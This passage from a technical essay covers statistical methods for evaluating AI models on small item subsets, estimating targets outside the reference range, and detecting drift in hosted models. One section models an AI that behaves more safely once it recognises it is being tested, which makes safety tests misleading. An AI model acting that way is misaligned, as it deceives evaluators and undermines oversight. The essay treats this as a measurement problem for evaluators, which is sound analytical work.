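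Random selection solves this problem only if the estimate doesn't depend on the references being similar to the target. The plain average was as accurate for stronger targets as for similar ones. AIPW, which corrects its predictions using the errors in the random sample, beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with stronger targets. However, its average gain fell from 30 to 13 per cent, and was only 2 per cent with 200 items.

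Zhang and colleagues also measured how much more often each target agreed with its references on items than expected from their accuracies alone. For almost every method except the plain average, estimation errors were larger for targets less similar to their references. This included AIPW, which loses precision when its predictions are poor.

They also say that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, even for similar targets. But in their own results, the plain average had an average error of 3.3 points with 100 items, while regression had 2.9 with 50.

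### The reply from BayesAME

To address these doubts, Cordero Encinar and colleagues took the ten best models as targets, discarded the next 20 per cent to leave a gap, and drew the references from the rest. On six benchmarks with pass-or-fail scores, BayesAME's weighted error was 10 to 31 per cent below that of the plain average, compared with 20 to 37 per cent below for ordinary targets. Their version of regression on random items had 4 to 15 times the plain average's error.

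So past results can still be useful for targets outside the reference range. The evidence for choosing items carefully is weaker. BayesAME chose its items on only two of the six benchmarks, where doing so cut the error by a further 5 and 9 per cent compared with its own estimate from random items. On the other four, it reverted to random selection. A Bayesian version of AIPW with random items came within 8 per cent of BayesAME's error on all six.

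The two papers' results therefore differ less than they appear to. In both, regression fails badly for stronger targets, while a random sample with a suitable correction does modestly better than the plain average.

### New families and later releases

A model can be unfamiliar without being stronger than its predecessors. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested both kinds of novelty. Their method adds items greedily, favouring those whose results are informative about the reference models' overall scores but share little information with the items already chosen. It then predicts the full score with a regression that allows for pairs of items. With 30 reference models and a tenth of the items, the root-mean-square errors in percentage points were:

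| Targets | References | Chosen items, regression | Random items, plain average | Random items, AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | Full range | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| A family absent from the references | Other families | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Top 30% | Bottom 70% | 8.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Top 30% | Bottom 50% | 11.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Leaving out a model family made almost no difference, probably because its members' scores were within the range of the other models. The method did much worse when the targets scored outside the references' range, even with no gap between the two groups. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) also fell, from 0.84 to 0.51, when the references came from the bottom half of models, while random items gave 0.76. The method favours items of medium difficulty, and Bowyer and colleagues warn that a much stronger model may pass every item in the chosen set.

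Results for whole benchmarks are more mixed. Smola chose five benchmarks using older models and predicted the other scores of models that appeared later. The last column is a control, which splits the same models at random instead of by date. All values are R²:

| Collection | Older models | Newer models | Facility location | Random benchmarks | Facility location, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
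| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.382 | 0.694 |
| MTEB | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.647 | 0.784 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.655 | 0.698 |

These R² values compare a method's errors with those from always predicting the older models' average, so a method can score well just by detecting a general improvement in the newer models. When Smola used the newer models' own average instead, the value for HELM Lite fell to 0.371, which was 0.311 below the control. On a collection from the research group Epoch AI, with a cutoff of January 2025, it fell to −0.963, and no selection method scored above zero. Detecting a general improvement helps to estimate a new model's failure rate, but not to distinguish one new model from another.

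Smola also held out whole families of models. On the MMLU subjects, R² fell only from 0.919 to 0.899, but on MTEB, which tests text-embedding models, it fell from 0.767 to 0.621. Leaving out a family hardly changed which benchmarks were chosen, so the loss on MTEB came mostly from the predictions. The effect varied widely between families, with values from 0.32 for Jina AI's models to 0.87 for Minish Lab's.

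Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models, each time using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. They count the known scores as predictions with zero error, which makes the 2.6 figure look better than it is. For a model with 25 scores, ten of them known, the median is the third-smallest error among the 15 real predictions. They also advise choosing again which benchmarks to run whenever the table of past scores changes.

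### How old results lose information

A perfectly accurate test describes the model only as it was on that day. Suppose the true failure rate then follows a random walk, changing each week by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance q. If the test's estimate had variance r, its variance as an estimate of the failure rate t weeks later is

r + qt

Take a target that fails about 20 per cent of the pool, and let its failure rate drift with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point a week, so that q = 1. A random sample of 100 items has a standard error of 4 points, so r = 16. A sample of 1,600 items has a standard error of 1 point, so r = 1. (This ignores the finite-pool correction.)

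| Weeks since the test | Standard error, 100 items | Standard error, 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 24 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 48 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

After r/q weeks, an old result is as informative as a fresh test with half as many items. In this example, a result from 100 items is worth 50 fresh items after 16 weeks and 25 after 48 weeks. An evaluator who needs a standard error of at most 5 points must test again after 9 weeks with the small sample and after 24 weeks with the large one, so using sixteen times as many items keeps the result useful for less than three times as long.

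It is therefore better to spread a budget over time. Suppose the evaluator can run 520 items a year. Running them all at once gives a standard error of 1.8 points at first, but the root-mean-square error over the year is 5.3 points. Running ten freshly drawn items a week and combining them with the earlier results does better. If V is the variance after each weekly update, the variance just before the next one is V + q. Combining that estimate with a new one of variance r gives

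V = (V + q)r / (V + q + r), so V = [−q + √(q² + 4qr)] / 2

With ten items a week, r = 160 and V settles at 12.2, a standard error of 3.5 points.

Which items to run again depends on what has drifted. If the whole pool becomes harder or easier together, any informative items will reveal the change, but if harmful and harmless requests drift separately, the evaluator must test both kinds. A selection algorithm can account for separate drift by treating each kind's drift since the last test as an unknown parameter. The posterior variance then rises between tests, and greedy selection favours items of the kind whose drift adds most to the uncertainty about the failure rate.

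A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on the day of the test, but that estimate goes out of date if the model later changes, as it would with any other way of choosing items.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Real models tend to change abruptly, when a provider alters something, so the time since a test is a poor guide to whether its results are out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two causes. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. In both cases, the evaluator uses the same name as before, and nothing in the response indicates the change.

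*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes by recording the probabilities that hosted models gave to their output tokens (words or parts of words). It detected one change in xAI's Grok 4 between July and October 2025, one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service between June and December, and three in a DeepSeek model on the hosting service Fireworks over the same months. These examples don't show how common changes are, because the paper favored endpoints where it had found changes. A detected change may also be harmless. In one case the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text.

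*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. The provider could update the model without changing that name.

A model's behaviour can also change while its version stays fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one pinned checkpoint (a model version that is supposed to stay the same) in June and August. By August, one component of the model's bias had halved while a related one had not changed, and the model had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary matters. It used extended reasoning on 59 per cent of runs in June and on all runs in August.

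A simple way to look for changes like these is to run the same items again. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, defines drift between versions as the share D of requests whose outcome changes. For pass-or-fail items, let G be the share that newly fail and L the share that newly pass. Then

D = G + L, and the failure rate changes by G − L

The failure rate can't change by more than D, but it can stay the same even when D is large. If 5 per cent of items newly fail and another 5 per cent newly pass, one item in ten has a different outcome but the failure rate is unchanged.

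Some disagreement is just variation between runs. In a 2023 comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, cited in the calibrated-instrument paper, repeating questions to the same version gave disagreement rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. An evaluator should run the items twice before an update to measure this background rate, then compare D with it after the update.

Running the same items before and after also measures the change in the failure rate more precisely. The difference between an item's two scores is 1, 0 or −1, so with k items the variance of the estimated change is

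[D − (G − L)²] / k

Suppose the failure rate rises from 20 to 22 per cent, with G = 5 per cent and L = 3 per cent. If the same 100 items are run both times, the standard error of the estimated change is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points if a separate random sample of 100 items is used each time. Repeating the same items doesn't correct any error in the original sample, such as its happening to be too easy. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one.

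### When earlier items affect later ones

All the methods so far assume that the order of the test items makes no difference. This assumption is reasonable if each item starts a new session, but it fails for an agent that remembers earlier tasks or a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test.

Suppose a model fails 20 per cent of harmful requests when it has no suspicion that it is being tested, and 2 per cent once it has recognised the test. After each request in a session, it has a 10 per cent chance of recognising the test if it hasn't done so already. The expected share of failures in a session of k requests is

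0.02 + 0.18 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) / (0.1k)

| Requests in the session | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 10 | 13.7% |
| 100 | 3.8% |

If real users send single requests, the relevant rate is 20 per cent, and a longer test gives an estimate further from it. Shuffling the items makes no difference, because every order has the same expected result. The usual standard error for 100 items would be about 1.9 points, so the evaluator would be confident in an estimate that is badly wrong.

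Here the value of a set of items is undefined until the evaluator specifies the order in which to run them. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, and each may give a different expected error. A selection algorithm can still compute a posterior variance, because the formula ignores order. Greedy selection can still come close to the best value of that formula, but this guarantee does not cover the error of the actual test.

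The same difficulty arises when the wording or software around the items changes. The evaluation harness is the software that presents the questions and scores the answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2024 finding by Biderman and colleagues that changing the harness can shift a model's score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points. That is more than the standard error from running only 100 items in the earlier example. A set of items chosen from results under one harness may therefore be a poor choice under another.

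Starting a new session for each item prevents earlier items from affecting later ones, but it doesn't help if the model can recognise a test from a single item. In that case, even running every item in the pool gives the wrong failure rate for ordinary use, and the evaluator needs items that look more like real requests.

If users rely on an agent's memory, resetting it before each task would remove part of the behaviour that matters. The evaluator can instead treat a whole session as one item, with a fixed sequence of tasks and a single score. The value of a set of sessions is then well defined, provided that nothing carries over between sessions. This leaves far fewer independent items, since a hundred tasks in sessions of ten give only ten scores.

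Before choosing a design, an evaluator can check whether wording and conversation history affect the model's answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran the same prompts as exact repeats, with small changes of wording, and with the model's previous answer added to the next prompt. Comparing the last two conditions with the exact repeats separates the effects of wording and history from ordinary variation between runs. The study excluded runs in which the model refused, but a safety test should keep them because a change in refusals may be the effect the evaluator is looking for.

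### What survives an inaccurate objective

When the value of a set is well defined but the evaluator can only estimate it, part of the greedy guarantee survives. Let f(S) be the true value of a set and g(S) the estimated one. Suppose the estimate is within a fraction ε of the truth for every set:

(1 − ε) f(S) ≤ g(S) ≤ (1 + ε) f(S)

Let G be the greedy set and O the set that is truly best, and suppose greedy selection guarantees a fraction α of the best value of g. Then:

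1. f(G) ≥ g(G)/(1 + ε), by the right-hand inequality.
2. g(G) ≥ α g(O), because the best value of g is at least g(O).
3. g(O) ≥ (1 − ε) f(O), by the left-hand inequality.

Putting these together gives

f(G) ≥ α × (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) × f(O)

This requires g itself to be submodular, or to have some other property that gives greedy selection its factor α. Information gain computed from an estimated covariance matrix qualifies if the noise is independent. Facility location with estimated similarities also qualifies.

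The situation is much worse if f is submodular but errors in the estimate make g irregular. Each greedy step can then go wrong separately. The same inequalities, applied to one step at a time with ρ = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), give

f(Sₜ₊₁) ≥ ρ [f(Sₜ) + (f(O) − f(Sₜ))/k]

With a budget of 100 items, the two guarantees are:

| ε | Estimated objective is submodular | Only the true objective is submodular |
|---|---|---|
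| 1% | 62% | 31% |
| 5% | 57% | 9% |
| 10% | 52% | 4% |
| 25% | 38% | 1% |

So it is safer to estimate a covariance matrix once and compute every set's value from it than to estimate each set's value separately.

For the variance of the failure rate, an evaluator can express the condition in terms of the statistical model. If the estimated noise variances and the estimated prior variance of every weighted sum of the parameters are within a fraction ε of their true values, so is the posterior variance for every set of items. This follows because the posterior variance never falls when the prior covariance or the noise increases, and multiplying both by a constant multiplies the posterior variance by the same constant. The bound on greedy selection's variance then grows by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). In the earlier red-team pool, where the bound was 2.1 times the smallest possible variance,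 an ε of 10 per cent raises it to 2.6 times. This factor accounts only for the effect on the choice of items, and using the inaccurate covariances to estimate the failure rate adds further error.

A table of reference models rarely meets this condition. With 15 references and 1,500 items, the estimated covariance matrix assigns zero variance to most directions in which a new target could differ. If the true variance in any of those directions is positive, ε is at least 1 and the guarantee is worthless. Even a covariance matrix that is accurate for past models is of little use for a target unlike them.

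### Choosing items for several possible targets

If an evaluator can't tell which earlier models the target will resemble, they can choose items that work reasonably well for each possibility. Suppose there are m scenarios, such as "like the older models" and "like the latest ones", and scenario j has its own monotone submodular objective fⱼ. In robust selection, the goal is to find the set of items with the highest value in its worst scenario.

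Plain greedy selection can fail badly at maximizing the worst-case value across scenarios. Suppose item A has a value of 1 in the first scenario and 0 in the second, item B has a value of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and item C has a value of 0.01 in both. With a budget of two items, the best choice is A and B, which have a worst-case value of 1 together. But each has a worst-case value of 0 alone, so greedy selection picks C first and ends with a set whose worst-case value is only 0.01. This can happen because the minimum of several submodular functions isn't always submodular. Here, B adds nothing to the worst-case value by itself but adds 1 once A is in the set.

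The solution is to set a goal c and stop giving credit to any scenario that has reached it:

g(S) = (1/m) Σ min(fⱼ(S), c), summed over the scenarios

This function is submodular, and it equals c only when every scenario has reached the goal. It is the basis of Saturate, an algorithm that Krause and colleagues published in 2008. Suppose some set of k items reaches the goal in every scenario. By the proof of the 63 per cent guarantee, after t greedy steps g is within ce^(−t/k) of c. If any scenario were still more than a fraction δ short of the goal, g would be more than δc/m short. Every scenario must therefore have reached at least 1 − δ of the goal once

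t ≥ k ln(m/δ)

The evaluator can find the highest workable c by trial and error. This guarantee requires a larger budget. In the worst case, reaching 90 per cent of the goal that 100 ideally chosen items could reach takes 300 items with two scenarios, 392 with five and 530 with twenty. The budget triples with only two scenarios, but grows slowly as more are added.

The actual price can be far lower. Take the earlier pool of 9,000 easy items and 1,000 hard ones, with a budget of 100. In scenario 1, the target fails 1 per cent of the easy items and 41 per cent of the hard ones. In scenario 2, it fails 5 per cent of both:

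| Easy / hard items | Standard error, scenario 1 | Standard error, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 / 35 | 1.39 points | 2.46 points |
| 80 / 20 | 1.49 points | 2.25 points |
| 90 / 10 | 1.82 points | 2.18 points |

The first split is best for scenario 1 and the last for scenario 2. The middle split gives a standard error only 7 per cent above the best in scenario 1 and 3 per cent above the best in scenario 2. Minimising the larger of the two standard errors would give 90/10, because scenario 2 always has the larger one, but this ignores how much the standard error rises in scenario 1. A better rule here is to minimise the largest percentage increase over each scenario's lowest standard error.

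Robust selection protects only against the scenarios on the list. If a new model passes items that every earlier model failed, scenarios built from earlier models will all be wrong about it in the same way.
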